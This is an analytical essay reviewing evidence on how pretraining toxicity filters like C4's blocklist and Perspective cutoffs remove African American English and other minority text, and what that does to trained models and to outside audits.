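The case against removal is strongest for pages like those on same-sex marriage that C4's blocklist removed. Stranisci and colleagues' two annotators would also have kept most of the sentences that filters flagged. But when Dodge and colleagues sampled removed pages containing the word "lesbian", most were sexual or offensive. Removing such pages may even benefit lesbians, since a model trained on them could learn to associate the word mainly with sex.

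Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar data. Longpre and colleagues recount that Dodge and colleagues recommended against this kind of filtering in 2021 because it removed text by and about minorities. Luccioni and Viviano wanted stronger filters that same year because they still found hate speech and sexually explicit text after filtering.

For African American English, the best evidence comes from the three native speakers who judged C4 pages for Deas and colleagues. When they found features of the dialect in a text, they rated on four-point scales whether a native speaker had written it, whether it could reflect stereotypes or harmful representations of the dialect or its speakers, and whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to generate it in response to a user. They judged 28.9% of these texts in the finished C4 inappropriate and 24.5% stereotype-reinforcing.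 Both shares were higher in the version of C4 from before the blocklist, so the blocklist did remove some text that the speakers objected to.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. After the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, the kappa for agreement between raters was 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotypes, the latter no better than chance. Deas and colleagues expected low agreement because they avoided detailed definitions to capture each rater's own view. The kappas are also very imprecise, since each pair of raters shared only about 14 texts for these questions. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for a single pair extends about 0.6 in either direction.

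The disagreement matters because most of the texts had only one rater. Suppose each of three raters independently called 24.5% of texts stereotyped. Then 57% of the texts would be called stereotyped by at least one rater, 15% by a majority, and only 1.5% by all three. A builder who wanted to remove stereotyped text would have to decide whose judgment counts.

The questions about appropriateness and stereotypes also measure different things. One rater scored a short post with a misspelled swear word as completely inappropriate to generate but not at all stereotyped. The paper's abstract combines the two results into a claim that more than 25% of the texts may be inappropriate and reinforce stereotypes, but the paper doesn't report how many had both problems.

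Text that a model should never write can still be worth training on. Deas and colleagues treat text that is appropriate to generate as appropriate to include in the corpus. But they also cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that write in mainstream English. Those users may still want a chatbot to understand them when they write in African American English, which it has to learn from training text in that dialect.

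Some authors would rather not be in the corpus. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more dialect text without its speakers' consent and involvement could put their privacy at risk and spread a misleading picture of how they talk. A removal rate counts a page as a loss even when its author would want it removed.

However, a filter is a poor substitute for consent. If a blocklist removes 42% of a group's pages, the other 58% stay in the corpus whether or not their authors want them there. Removing toxic text also doesn't reliably protect privacy. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents were more likely to contain personal information in one corpus, the Pile, which was built from 22 sources, but not in C4.

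### What filtering does to a trained model

Even if the removed text was worth keeping, a model may not be noticeably worse without it. Longpre and colleagues tested toxicity filters as well as quality filters. They scored C4 with Perspective, removed text that scored above a cutoff, and trained a model on the rest. They also tried C4's blocklist. The table shows how each model's average results differed from those of a model trained on C4 without either filter.

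| Filter | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, cutoff 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective, cutoff 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Removing the least toxic text instead | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

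Stricter filters made the models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. The blocklist removed 21.4% of the text, about 1.5 times as much as Perspective with a cutoff of 0.7, but reduced toxic output by about the same amount. This suggests that C4's builders could have kept much of what the blocklist removed without making the model more toxic.

The effect on minorities is mixed. Scores on ToxiGen, a recognition test made up of subtle attacks on minority groups, fell by less than one point even with the strictest filter. Most of the overall decline came from hateful posts designed to fool classifiers.

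The researchers also had the models continue prompts about gender, race and religion, and the blocklist cut the rate of toxic continuations by about 40%. That would benefit the people in those prompts. But the researchers also used Perspective to judge which continuations were toxic, so a model could achieve a low rate just by avoiding words to which Perspective gives high scores.

None of these tests used African American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tested the dialect, but on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and with methods that reduce toxicity after pretraining. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minorities. Another method, at strong settings, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to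 perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

The researchers also had crowdworkers compare the models' writing with the original GPT-2's. The methods reduced quality more when the prompt was in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject. If a chatbot behaved this way, speakers of the dialect would have to switch to standard English to get good answers.

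These results show that reducing toxicity can make a model much worse at handling a dialect, but they don't measure the effect of a pretraining filter. Of the four methods, the closest to pretraining filtering was further training on harmless comments. A filter based on the same labelled comments could have a similar bias, but its effect on a model could be much larger or smaller.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

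No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained language models with and without a pretraining filter and compared them on dialect or identity text, though several recent experiments test part of the question.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, which made up to 25% of the mix. Models trained with more 4chan were better at recognising toxic text. They also produced more of it, but steering them then reduced their toxicity more effectively. This weakens one argument for toxicity filters. It doesn't show what a model loses when a filter removes dialect, because abusive posts are not a substitute for a group's own writing.

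*SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, compared the scores Dolma's filters gave each slang term with how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted text containing the term. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with prediction. Quality scores correlated negatively with bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, so the model did worse on terms with low quality scores. (The paper's explanation gets this direction backwards.) The quality filter may have left the model with too few examples of those terms. But unusual wording could cause both the low scores and the poor predictions, even in a model trained on unfiltered text.

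The best evidence that removing one genre can make a model worse at part of a dialect comes from Québec French. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) gave a model with 1.35 billion parameters further training on 30 million tokens, then repeated the training with one type of text left out each time. Without literary text, the model's score on regional expressions fell from 33.7% to 28.3%, which erased nearly all the gains from the extra training. Its grammar score changed by less than a point. Leaving out Wikipedia, which had twice as much text as the literary portion, did not change the score on regional expressions.

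The researchers chose which genre to leave out, so this wasn't a test of a filter. But it supports the view that a filter's indirect effects matter. A filter that treated Québec French like any other French could still keep a model from learning many of the region's expressions if it removed most of the fiction.

*FineVision* (2025) cites the closest match to the missing experiment, a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues of models trained on pairs of images and text. Keeping only the English pairs reduced a model's understanding of other cultures and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups, but raised its scores on Western-centred tests. A developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the filter improved the model.

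Yang, who found higher perplexity for African American English in all nine models tested, next plans controlled experiments on the causes. For C4's blocklist, such an experiment would need four corpora: C4 before filtering, C4 after filtering, C4 with the same amount of text removed at random, and the filtered corpus with the removed dialect pages put back. If models trained on the corpus with the pages put back predict real dialect text better than models trained on the filtered corpus, then removing those pages made the models worse at predicting the dialect.

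Training the models would take a modest amount of compute. Li and colleagues trained each of their models in under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so three similar runs on each corpus would take at most about 2,300 chip-hours in total. The main risk is that the effect would be too small to detect, since pages labelled as African American English make up only about 0.1% of C4 even before the blocklist is applied.

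### Filters that outsiders can't examine

All of this evidence comes from filters and training data that researchers could obtain or rebuild. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports shows that this is rarely possible for commercial models. Their table groups related models into 37 entries and lists ten, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, as not mentioning any strategy for removing harmful text. Alpaca and Zephyr are also among the ten, but arguably don't belong there because they are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models and had no pretraining filter of their own.

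The remaining reports often give little detail. For four more entries, including Gemini and Llama 3, the table lists only a safety policy. Google's Gemma report mentions its heuristics and classifiers against harmful or low-quality text only in a single general paragraph. Longpre and colleagues add that developers who do document their filters rarely explain why they chose them.

Stranisci and Hardmeier report that several developers published their filters and data after a wave of criticism in 2021, but that most now release neither. The newest models in their survey date from late 2024, so it doesn't cover any of today's leading models. It also focuses on filters for harmful text and leaves out language identifiers. A developer that doesn't mention a filter may still have used one.

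OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's filters, their cutoffs or the text that reached them, so nobody outside the company can calculate a removal rate. A critic therefore can't claim that the 42% removal rate for African American English in C4 applies to GPT-4, or even that GPT-4's filters removed the dialect more often than White-aligned English. The lack of disclosure is also no reason to assume that there was no gap.

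Testing the finished model doesn't solve this problem. If a chatbot handles a dialect badly, a filter may have removed too much of it, but the crawl may also have contained very little of it, or later training may have rewarded standard English.

An auditor needs to know the cutoff a developer used as well as the classifier. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Google used Perspective in training Gemini. Perspective's documentation recommends cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9, and in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, a cutoff of 0.3 removed 39% of C4 while a cutoff of 0.9 removed 5%. An auditor who knows only the classifier can find out which group's text gets worse scores, but not whether the filter removed a few of that group's pages or a large part of its writing.
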